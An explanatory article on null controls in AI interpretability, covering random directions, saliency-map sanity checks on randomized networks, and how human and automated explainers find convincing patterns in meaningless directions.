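# Should interpretability tools abstain when a direction means nothing?

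## Directions, explanations and what it is for a direction to mean nothing

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside trained neural networks. A network turns its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer into an output. These numbers result from training and have no labels. Interpretability tools translate them into something a person can read, such as a heat map over a photograph, a label for a pattern of numbers, or a sentence of English.

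Many of these tools return an explanation whatever they are given. Researchers have tested them on networks with random weights, shuffled labels and randomly generated vectors, and have often got explanations that look much like the explanations of real things. One obvious fix is to let the tools abstain. Whether that is the right fix depends partly on what it is for a direction to mean nothing, which can be several different things.

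### Activations and directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one position in its input. In a language model, each position is a token, which is a word or part of one. An activation in Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model, has 5,120 entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a toy network computes the activation (3, 1, 2) on the word "kitten". A direction is a vector of length one in the same space, for example (0.6, 0, 0.8). The dot product of an activation with a direction measures how strongly the direction is present in the activation. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, which for "kitten" gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. On the word "invoice" the network computes (−4, 5, 3), and the dot product is −2.4 + 0 + 2.4 = 0, so this activation contains nothing of the direction even though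 it is longer than the first. Dividing the dot product by the activation's length gives the cosine, which ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on that length. For "kitten" it is about 0.91.

If the dot product is high on kittens and otters and low on invoices, a researcher may be tempted to name the direction "furriness", an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). The bet that this works in general is the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

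h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + …

where h(x) is the activation on input x, each ρ is the degree to which x has some property, and each w is the direction for that property. The classic evidence, which *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) reviews, comes from pairs of words: the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" roughly equals "king" minus "queen", as if one direction carried gender. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer a reason to expect this. In their simplified model of language, learning to predict the next token by gradient descent is enough to push concepts toward a linear encoding. The hypothesis is looser than the formula makes it look, though. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that disagree about which representations count as the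 same.

A space of 5,120 dimensions has room for only 5,120 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more than 5,120 things. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Shi and colleagues give an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, the activation's dot products with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the feature strengths exactly. If all three features are active at equal strength, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as for an input with no features at all. The scheme works as long as features are rarely active together. It also crowds the space, leaving no empty region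 where a meaningless direction could be far from all the meaningful ones.

### What the tools take in and put out

A saliency map gives each feature of one input to a network, such as a pixel in an image, a score meant to show how much that feature mattered to one of the network's possible outputs. People usually view the scores as a heat map laid over the image.

A probe is a small classifier. A researcher collects activations from many inputs, labels each input (for example, as a positive or negative review) and fits the classifier to predict the label from the activation. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new examples. If the probe is linear, its weights define a direction.

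A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a latent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on the small language model Gemma-2-2B, with between 80 and 320 latents active at a time. Latents don't come with descriptions, so a person or model, called an explainer, has to write them. Here, a language model read up to fifteen passages that strongly activated a latent and wrote a short description. A separate copy of the model then used only that description to guess which of 100 passages activated the latent. Half of them did. The auto-interpretability score is the accuracy of these guesses, and random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

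The newest tools are language models that take activations as direct input. An activation oracle, as described in *Activation Oracles* (2025), takes in activations and a question in English and answers in English. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) built a similar tool that takes in a direction and writes example passages instead of a description. Anyone can check the passages by running the original network on them and measuring how well the activations line up with the direction.

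### Null controls and five kinds of nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. According to the standard analysis of the day, spots in its brain predicted the emotions shown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this example to neural networks. The salmon served as a null control, which is a run of the same procedure on an input built to lack what the tool should find. If the output looks just as good on that input, it isn't evidence that the tool has found what it was looking for.

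Experimenters take away different things, however, and "this means nothing" changes its sense accordingly.

Researchers may randomize the network, keeping its architecture but replacing its weights with random numbers, so that it has learned nothing. Its activations still depend on the input, because different words go in as different vectors and come out as different vectors. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe for sentiment beat chance on 300 sentences from film reviews that were run through a randomized copy of the language model BERT. Sentiment can therefore be read off a layer of a network that hasn't learned to represent it. In milder versions of the test, researchers re-randomize a single block of layers or stop training early to find out how much learning a result needs.

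Researchers may keep the trained network and randomize the direction. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, drew 50 random directions at each layer of a trained model and compared their effects with those of selected sparse autoencoder latents. Most of the random directions had no consistent effect, though some evoked ideas such as "Burdens".

A direction can also mean nothing because the labels are random, even when the network and its activations are real. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) includes a direction fitted to shuffled "energy" scores for a set of texts. The fitting procedure returned a direction, as it always will, but deleting that direction from the activations barely hurt a probe for the true scores. Scrambling can also leave a direction partly aligned with the one it should replace, as can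 happen with a control in *SteerCheck* (2026), a paper on audits of methods that push a model along a direction. The control randomly flips the sign of each difference between paired examples before averaging them.

A fourth possibility is a vector that the network would never produce. It may contain the same numbers as a random direction, but it is used differently. Every activation has some dot product with a random direction, so one can ask what varies along it. Giving a tool the same numbers as if they were an activation amounts to asking what the network was representing at a moment that never happened. De Schamphelaere and colleagues generated passages that reached an average cosine of 0.76 with real activations and 0.05 with random directions. The two scores are not strictly comparable, and the failed search does not rule out that some text could come closer, but ordinary text seems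 to rarely produce activations near such vectors. Researchers can also create activations of this kind by accident. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, often got degenerate text when they added a vector to a model's activations in its early layers.

In the last case, the direction is real but the explanation still fails. Sometimes a probe can read a property that no later layer of the network depends on. Shi and colleagues therefore grade claims about a feature on six levels, from "some decoder can detect it" up to "an account built on it predicts what the network does under new interventions". Sometimes the failure is in putting the property into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes concepts that a linear probe can read from the activations but an oracle fails to name. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested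 a case where they knew the right answer because they had planted it. They trained small add-ons to a model to react to particular three-digit codes, such as 864, and the add-ons fired on 95 percent of fresh prompts containing their code. When the text generator received the directions that detect the codes, none of its 512 passages contained the right code. A tool that reported "nothing here" would have been wrong, because those directions have about as definite a meaning as a direction can have.

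### Why a random direction is never quite empty

If w is a fixed direction in n dimensions and u is another direction drawn uniformly at random, their dot product has a typical size of 1/√n. The squared entries of u add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/n. If we rotate the axes so that w is the first, the dot product is the first entry of u, so its square also averages 1/n. The typical size is 0.58 in three dimensions, so random directions overlap a good deal. In 5,120 dimensions it is 0.014, so random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular but almost never exactly perpendicular.

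Small overlaps matter for two reasons. First, some concept is always closest to a given direction, and its overlap tends to grow with the number of candidates. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used a dictionary of 131,072 latents on that 5,120-dimensional space. If its directions were spread evenly, the nearest one to a random direction would have a cosine of around 0.06, more than four times the typical value. Second, with enough texts, even a tiny correlation becomes statistically significant. If activations vary equally in every direction, the correlation across texts between two dot products equals the cosine between the two directions. A correlation of 0.014 is useless for prediction, but it typically passes the usual 5 percent significance test once the sample reaches about 20,000 texts, and researchers routinely scan millions of tokens.

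The problem is much worse in real activations because they do not vary equally in every direction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found a single dimension that held 59 percent of the variance in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, and another that held 32 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. In OLMo-3 the largest held 1.4 percent. Suppose a share s of the variance lies along one line. Two uniformly random directions are still nearly perpendicular, but each has a small component along that line, and the activations vary so much along it that it supplies about a share s of the variance in each direction's dot product with the activations. The two dot products are therefore correlated, positively or negatively, with a magnitude of roughly s. When s is 0.59, whatever drives that one dimension noticeably affects the dot products for nearly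 every random direction.

The phrase "random direction" is therefore incomplete without a description of how the direction was drawn. Korznikov and colleagues describe two methods: a uniform draw, and a draw with the covariance of real activations, which favors the directions in which activations vary more. *SteerCheck* has an intermediate method, a random mixture of the eight directions of greatest variance. A draw that matches the covariance is less meaningless than a uniform one because it resembles something the network might produce, though that resemblance can also make it seem the fairer control. Such draws can also be too similar to count as separate. Reblitz-Richardson put the 95th percentile of the cosine between them at 0.995 in the Qwen model, against 0.26 in OLMo-3. A comparison with directions that similar cannot distinguish a real finding from chance. The proposed fix is to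 rescale every dimension to equal variance before drawing.

### What counts as abstaining

An explainer abstains when it explicitly outputs that it has no supported explanation. Work on chatbots uses the word more broadly. Itai and colleagues adopt an earlier survey's definition, "the refusal to answer a query", and its three causes. The query may be ambiguous (when did *Casino Royale* come out, if more than one film has that title?), the model may lack the knowledge (who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist?), or an answer may conflict with human values (how does one pick the lock on a front door?). The invented novel is the example most like a random direction, because more knowledge would not reveal an author. *EARS* (2026), a paper on systems of cooperating AI agents, is closer to the sense used here because it treats abstention as a way to avoid unsupported responses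 when the evidence is insufficient.

A low score is different from an abstention. Someone other than the explainer usually computes the score after the explanation is written, and the explanation still reads like any other. De Schamphelaere and colleagues print a description of one latent that begins "Marks words in enumerative, list-building contexts" and continues confidently for several lines, though it scored 0.50, exactly chance. Activation oracles give answers without any measure of confidence, as Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. A rule that suppresses explanations below some score would turn low scores into abstentions, but someone has to adopt the rule and choose the threshold.

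A vague answer is not an abstention. "Words in various contexts" fits every direction, so no test can refute it, yet it is still presented as a finding. A general but correct explanation is different from a vague one. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about a performer's stage name and real name. The natural language autoencoder's explanation gave three different real names, all wrong. This is confabulation, a fluent claim that nothing in the explained object supports. "A sentence that gives someone's real name" would have been less specific but true, so an explainer can abstain on the name and still explain the rest.

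Refusals on policy grounds are the easiest to miscount as abstentions. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues asked a commercial language model to describe 512 latents from generated passages, its content filter blocked 56 of them. With ordinary web text as the examples, it blocked 6. The blocked latents may have clear meanings, so counting these refusals as abstentions would overstate how cautious the explainer is. Refusal and abstention may also be hard to separate inside a model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found that declining for lack of knowledge and declining for safety share a common direction, with differences mainly in the upper layers. Itai and colleagues could change one kind of declining by pushing activations along the direction for another. Training an explainer to abstain more often might therefore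 make it refuse more often too, and a count of declined answers would not distinguish the two.

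## Saliency maps computed on networks with random weights

Testing explanation tools on networks that have learned nothing goes back largely to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues. In one example, they trained a network to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, then used Guided Backpropagation, a popular saliency method, to map which parts of an X-ray mattered. When they replaced all the network's weights with random numbers and made the map again, the two maps were virtually indistinguishable. Anyone who took the first map as a sign that the trained network had learned to look at the right bones would have concluded the same about the randomized network.

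### How the maps are made

Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and S(x) the network's score for one class, such as "junco", a small bird. The simplest saliency map is the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

For each pixel, a gradient saliency map gives the rate at which the class score changes when that pixel changes slightly. If a tiny network computes the score S = 3x₁ − 2x₂ from two pixels, the gradient is (3, −2) for every image. In this case the map lists the network's weights, so it changes whenever they do.

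Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, which gives (3, −8) for the image (1, 4). Integrated Gradients is similar, but it averages the gradient over a series of images that fade in from a blank image to x, then multiplies that average by the difference between x and the blank image.

Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient is calculated. Most image networks contain ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. To get the gradient, a program works backward from the class score through the layers. Guided Backpropagation does the same but also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. The resulting maps look cleaner, but they don't show the true gradient.

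Grad-CAM starts from the output of the last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids that show where various patterns occur in the image. It weights each grid by the average gradient of S over that grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map is blurry, so people sometimes use Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies it by the Guided Backpropagation map to get fine detail back.

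### Randomizing the weights and the labels

In the weight randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues made a map with the trained network, replaced weights with random numbers, made a new map for the same image and measured how similar the two were. A method that depends on what the network has learned should give very different maps. They tried full randomization, which replaces every weight at once, and also randomized single layers while leaving the rest of the network intact. In cascading randomization, they started at the output and randomized one more layer at each step until they reached the input.

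The largest network was Inception v3, trained to recognize objects in ImageNet photos. Its top five guesses included the correct label 93.9 percent of the time. The cascade through it took 17 steps. Two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, read handwritten MNIST digits with 99.2 and 98.7 percent accuracy, respectively. The same designs were also trained on small pictures of clothes. The findings were the same whether the random weights came from a normal or a uniform distribution.

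They used several measures to compare maps. Rank correlation orders the pixels of each map by score and checks how well the two orders agree. They computed it once with the signs of the scores and once with absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps for brightness, contrast and pattern. They also summarized the directions of the edges in each region with a "histogram of gradients" and correlated the summaries. To estimate the similarity expected by chance, they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photos with pure noise. The average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on every measure, so chance does not explain a high score.

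The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same in every network, no matter how many layers were random. For Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the maps kept their signs. With signs, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but with absolute values it stayed high, and the outline of the junco remained visible after many steps of the cascade. Although Grad-CAM passed, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals on SSIM as those of the two guided methods.

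For the label randomization test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels right. The network could only do this by memorizing the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The gradient maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed too, but they still marked most of a digit as evidence for the network's answer. In the Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients maps, many scores changed sign, but the digit stayed clearly visible. An analyst who saw only these maps could easily take them for explanations of a working network.

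### Why the outlines survive

A Gradient × Input map of an MNIST image has the shape of the digit whatever the network's weights are, because the background pixels are zero and zero times any gradient is zero. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, the structure of the image still dominated the result.

Edges can also appear without this multiplication. The paper derives this for a network with one convolutional layer, which slides a small filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A single row of pixels is enough to see how it works. Suppose the brightness values are

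… 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 …

and the filter, picked at random, is (2, 1, −2). At each position the network computes twice the left neighbor, plus the pixel, minus twice the right neighbor. In the dark stretch this gives 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, and in the bright stretch 10 + 5 − 10 = 5. Both are positive, so the ReLUs there are on. At the last dark pixel the result is 2 + 1 − 10 = −7, and at the first bright pixel it is 2 + 5 − 10 = −3, so these two ReLUs are off.

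A pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights through which it reaches ReLUs that are on. Away from the edge all three weights count, and the gradient is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. Near the edge some of them drop out. The gradients of the eight pixels are

1, 1, −1, −2, 2, 3, 1, 1

so the map is flat except around the edge. Nobody trained the filter. The edge shows up because uniform regions switch the same ReLUs on and off everywhere, while an edge produces a different pattern.

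Adebayo and colleagues say only that "perhaps" something similar holds for networks with many layers. Plain gradients in deep networks tend to become noisy, which helps them change under randomization. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a smoothed version of the gradient map turns into a noisy edge detector rather than complete noise. Theoretical work by Nie and others suggests that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, even with random weights. The outlines come from the image and the network's architecture, and randomizing the weights changes neither. They also look convincing, because the edges of the main object are often what viewers expect a good network to focus on.

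### The dispute over the tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) raises the possibility that when a trained network and a random one give the same map, both maps are right. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may well respond to the digit too. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the maps are made from.

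Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what a random one responds to. In one, each image contained two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photo from a chosen group of classes determined the label. They adapted a network to this task until it reached about 77 percent accuracy. Its Guided Backpropagation maps highlighted the espresso, while those of a random network highlighted both photos. The method also passed when the task was to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half missing. They give example maps rather than similarity scores, but the examples are enough to show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on the weights. The X-ray map, however, still looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything, so it can't be used to check whether the network has learned that task.

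The result also depends on the kind of data, and the same formula can fail on photos but pass on text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the cascading test on Integrated Gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. On photos, the version with the multiplication kept the structure of the image, and removing it cut the SSIM score almost in half. On film review sentences read by BERT, both versions changed as soon as the first layer was randomized. BERT represents each word as a long vector whose entries mean nothing to a reader, so the researchers added up the scores within each vector to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores then largely cancel, which leaves little of the input's structure in the result.

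Another objection is that cascading randomization leaves much of the network unchanged. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a correct map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Strong signals also tend to survive randomization. They prove that if one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and the next layer's weights are random, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3 percent. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. In one such network, the class scores from before and after a layer was randomized were still clearly correlated. A faithful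 map should change little when the network changes little, but the cascading test counts this against the map. The objection is much weaker when every layer is random, as in the X-ray example.

The similarity measure can also reward the wrong thing. One factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between a patch of one map and the same patch of the other, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within the patches, and C is a small constant. For two unrelated patches of noise the covariance is about zero, and so is the score. A method that produced fresh noise every time would therefore come first in the ranking. This helps the gradient, which in deep ReLU networks statistically resembles noise.

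To check the ranking another way, Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image one by one and recorded how quickly the class score fell, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet photos. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. They concede that blurred photos are unnatural inputs, so this is not a perfect standard either, but it is at least applied to the trained network, which is the one people want explained.

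Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One variant averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them, and randomizes the network layer by layer, starting from the input. The averaging hurt the gradient-based methods most, as expected if noise had been helping them. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for a small part of the gap.

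Their other variant drops the comparison between maps. It measures the entropy of the scores in each map, meaning how evenly they spread over the range of values, and computes

(entropy with random weights − entropy with trained weights) / entropy with trained weights

on the assumption that a fully random network should yield a more disordered map. Under this test Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient, reversing the result from 2018. But in some settings Grad-CAM and two other methods ranked below a baseline that assigned scores at random, which makes the new ranking hard to trust as well.

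Binder and colleagues recommend using randomization only as a yes-or-no test of whether the map changes at all. All ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tried, including Guided Backpropagation, pass this test. It is very easy to pass, since it excludes an edge detector, which ignores the network entirely, but would accept a map that changes too little for anyone to notice.

### Sensitive to the weights, but not necessarily right

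Passing a weight randomization test shows that a saliency map depends on the network's weights, but not that it highlights what the network used. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* therefore describes the test as a necessary condition. Designers can also aim to pass it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified Gradient × Input so that the possible labels compete for each pixel, and the modified method passed. The paper claims only that the change "possibly" improves the maps, and a pass wouldn't support a much stronger claim.

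An explainer can do well on stability tests even when its explanations carry no information about the model. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) sets out four requirements for reliable explanations. An explanation should barely change when the input changes slightly, when further training changes the model slightly, or when the data shift slightly. It should also treat two features that carry the same information, such as height in inches and height in centimeters, as one. An explainer that returns the same random vector for every input and every model meets the first three requirements, because its output never changes, but not the fourth.

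Their reliability index has the same weakness. It is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation, so a constant explainer gets the maximum score of 1. When they used the constant explainer's scores to choose features for a simple predictor, the predictor explained none of the variation in the outcome. Features chosen with Gradient × Input explained 87 percent, though that method scored only 0.21 for stability over time. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient.

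Combining weight randomization with stability requirements rules out some meaningless explainers, but not all. An explainer that returns a fixed random vector fails weight randomization because it ignores the weights, and one that returns fresh noise fails the stability requirements. But an explainer that multiplies the network's weights by a fixed random matrix passes both, even though its map has nothing to do with how the network classifies an image. The map changes completely when the weights are randomized and only slightly when they change slightly.

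Researchers still sometimes treat passing the test as stronger evidence than it is. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) designed an image classifier whose decision is a sum of contributions from image patches, and ran the cascading test on its maps. The correlations with the original maps fell below 0.5, which they took to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The drop can't support that, since noise would have produced a larger one. Their paper has better evidence from another experiment, in which they revealed an ImageNet photo patch by patch, starting with the patches their map ranked highest. The average probability of the predicted class was 0.57, against 0.49 for the order given by Grad-CAM.

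More recent work uses null controls to decide whether to interpret a tool's output at all. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) prescribes nine checks to run before using its method to interpret a language model's neurons. Two are null controls, and if either fails, "nothing should be read". The other seven only limit how the readings can be used. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) similarly compares an AI agent's answers on real data with its answers on noise, because an agent that reports a finding in both cases has the same problem as the X-ray map. Korznikov and colleagues similarly use randomized networks to test sparse autoencoders.

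In all of these cases, an experiment built around the tool showed that there was nothing to explain. A saliency method can't show this by itself, because it scores every pixel whatever the network. A map of zeros could in principle mean "nothing", but a random network generally has nonzero gradients. Software also usually rescales a map before displaying it, which removes any warning a viewer might have got from the size of the gradients. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled their maps to run from −1 to 1, which makes a map whose largest score was 0.001 look as strong as one whose largest score was 10.

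## Descriptions written from the top examples of random directions

A person who describes a direction in words can report finding no pattern, which a saliency method cannot do. The person usually runs many texts through the network, sorts them by their dot product with the direction, and looks for something the top ten or so share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this with two readers and 33 random directions. Both readers found a pattern for 27 of the directions, and only one reader did for each of the other six.

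### Neuron 221 and the blind test

They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the last layer's activation at a marker that BERT puts at the start of its input. This activation has 768 entries, called neurons. A neuron's direction has a 1 in that neuron's position and 0 everywhere else.

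The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three sources. The top Quora questions included ones about the meaning of Eric Clapton's "Angel", Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill" and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences started with dates and described a football club's stadium plans or an RAF pilot who rammed a German bomber. In the novels, characters were taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Anyone who had looked at only one source could have written a confident description that didn't fit the other two.

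Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how common this is by showing people sets of ten sentences. Each set was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. Two people judged each set, knowing which source the sentences came from but not whether they were top-ranked or random. Any property shared by at least three sentences counted as a pattern, even equal length.

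| Sets of ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were also about equally strong for neurons and random directions. They covered an average of 6.8 and 6.9 of the ten sentences, compared with 5.1 in the random sets. Across the four sources, neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

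The samples are small, and the neurons are a weak positive control, because there is little reason to expect a single entry of this kind of activation to stand for a concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) found that such entries in a different language model were no more interpretable than random directions. The first two rows of the table may therefore both describe more or less arbitrary directions. The comparison with the third row is more informative. The annotators often reported no pattern for random sentences, so they weren't simply seeing patterns everywhere.

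### Why the top sentences agree

A toy example with two-dimensional activations shows how a random direction can pick out similar sentences. Suppose Quora questions about songs all have activations close to (5, 1), and questions about recipes close to (1, 5). We draw the direction (0.6, 0.8) at random. Its dot product is about 3.8 with the songs and 4.6 with the recipes, so the top ten questions are all about recipes. Wikipedia has no recipes, but it has sentences about battles, with activations close to (4, 4). Their dot product with the same direction is about 5.6, and the top ten sentences there are all about battles.

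An explainer who reads the first ten sentences and writes "recipes" describes those sentences correctly but is wrong to attribute the theme to the direction. Questions about songs score nearly as high as recipes, and battles score higher, so "recipes" is a poor guide to where the dot product is large. The theme appears because the network groups similar sentences together, and almost any direction will have some group at its far end.

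Bolukbasi and colleagues call a theme of this kind a local concept, meaning that sentences about it form a cluster but don't become steadily more common along any direction. A global concept becomes more common along one direction from any starting point. A dataset-level concept does so only within the region that one dataset occupies. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes for the illusion, and the first is that each dataset has its own region. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's source dataset with high accuracy, so the top-ranked sentences in one dataset needn't resemble those in another.

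The second cause is the clustering itself. The researchers tested this by checking whether the top sentences for a direction were about as close to each other as to their nearest neighbors in the whole space. On a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, directions with a pattern averaged 0.026, compared with 0.010 for directions without one. The difference is statistically clear overall, but not in either Wikipedia source alone. The researchers conclude that the patterns come primarily from local clusters, but both averages are so close to zero that it is hard to tell how much of the effect clusters explain.

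The third cause is annotator error. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another reported 40 patterns in 25. Some of these patterns were probably imaginary, but imagination can't explain most of the 82 percent, because both annotators found a pattern in only 14 percent of the random sets.

Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. A sentence whose activation lies far from the others tends to have a large dot product with many directions. A question about the word "lolos" in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most distant 1 percent of Quora questions took 48 percent of all top-ten places. The description "song titles" may therefore reflect Quora's outliers more than neuron 221. Outliers do not fully explain the illusion, however, because it persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 10 percent.

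Some neurons do track the frequency of particular words in all four sources. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. If the groups were in random order, this would happen 1.7 percent of the time. It happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs within a single source, and for 1.9 percent in all four. If the order were random and independent in each source, only about one pair in 13 million would show the trend in all four. The words that showed it most often include "can", "is" and "are". Such a trend is hard to find from a neuron's top ten sentences, because they usually have something more striking in common.

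### Scoring a description on new text

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, from passages that strongly activated them. They also tested the descriptions with simulation scoring, which was not applied to the patterns that annotators found in BERT. In this test, a language model sees only the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. According to OpenAI's shorter account of the work, which has the same title, the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Out of 307,200 neurons, a little over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

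Bills and colleagues started with random directions and optimized them. In each round, GPT-4 described the current direction, a model simulated activations from the description, and the researchers adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulation. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that after repeated rounds the average score in layer 10 was 0.718, against 0.147 for that layer's neurons. The optimized directions were no longer random, so 0.718 is not the result of a null control. It shows that researchers can find directions that fit a description well without checking what the network does with them.

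As a null control, Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 sparse autoencoder latents with 150 random directions in the small language model Pythia-70M. For each one, they took the 20 fragments of web text with the highest activations and showed GPT-4 five of them. GPT-3.5 then simulated the activations on five more of the top fragments and five random ones.

In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than the random directions. Their advantage shrank in later layers, and in the last one they were hardly better than the alternatives. This could mean that sparse autoencoders work less well there, or that late features are easier to recognize from their effect on the network's output, which GPT-4 wasn't given.

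These are averages, and some latents still got bad descriptions. GPT-4 described one of the first five latents in one layer as "actions performed by a subject or object", and that description scored −0.11. The procedure skipped any latent that was active in fewer than 20 fragments, but that rule wouldn't exclude a random direction, which has a positive dot product with plenty of text.

Mixing top and random fragments can also inflate a score. Suppose a direction's activations are 8, 10 and 9 on the three tokens of a top fragment, and 1, 0 and 2 on the three tokens of a random one. A simulator that predicts 9 for every token in the top fragment and 0 for every token in the random one gets a correlation of 0.98, though it explains none of the variation within either fragment. The 2023 forum post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a forerunner of Cunningham and colleagues'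 paper, describes a real case. Some neurons were highly active throughout passages full of numbers, so a description such as "numeric values" did well on the mixed score. By that measure, the latents in one layer were no better than the neurons. When the top and random fragments were scored separately, the latents beat every baseline on both.

The comparison in the same post could be unfair because a latent is active only above a learned threshold, which filters out noise, and a plain random direction has no such threshold. The post therefore reports a test in which the random directions were given a similar one, which made no noticeable difference to their mixed scores.

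Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to predict a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed yes-or-no tests that take less. One is detection, the passage-guessing test that Korznikov and colleagues used. Another is fuzzing, in which some tokens in each passage are highlighted and the scorer decides whether those tokens activate the direction. A description that gives the right words but leaves out the context they appear in can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

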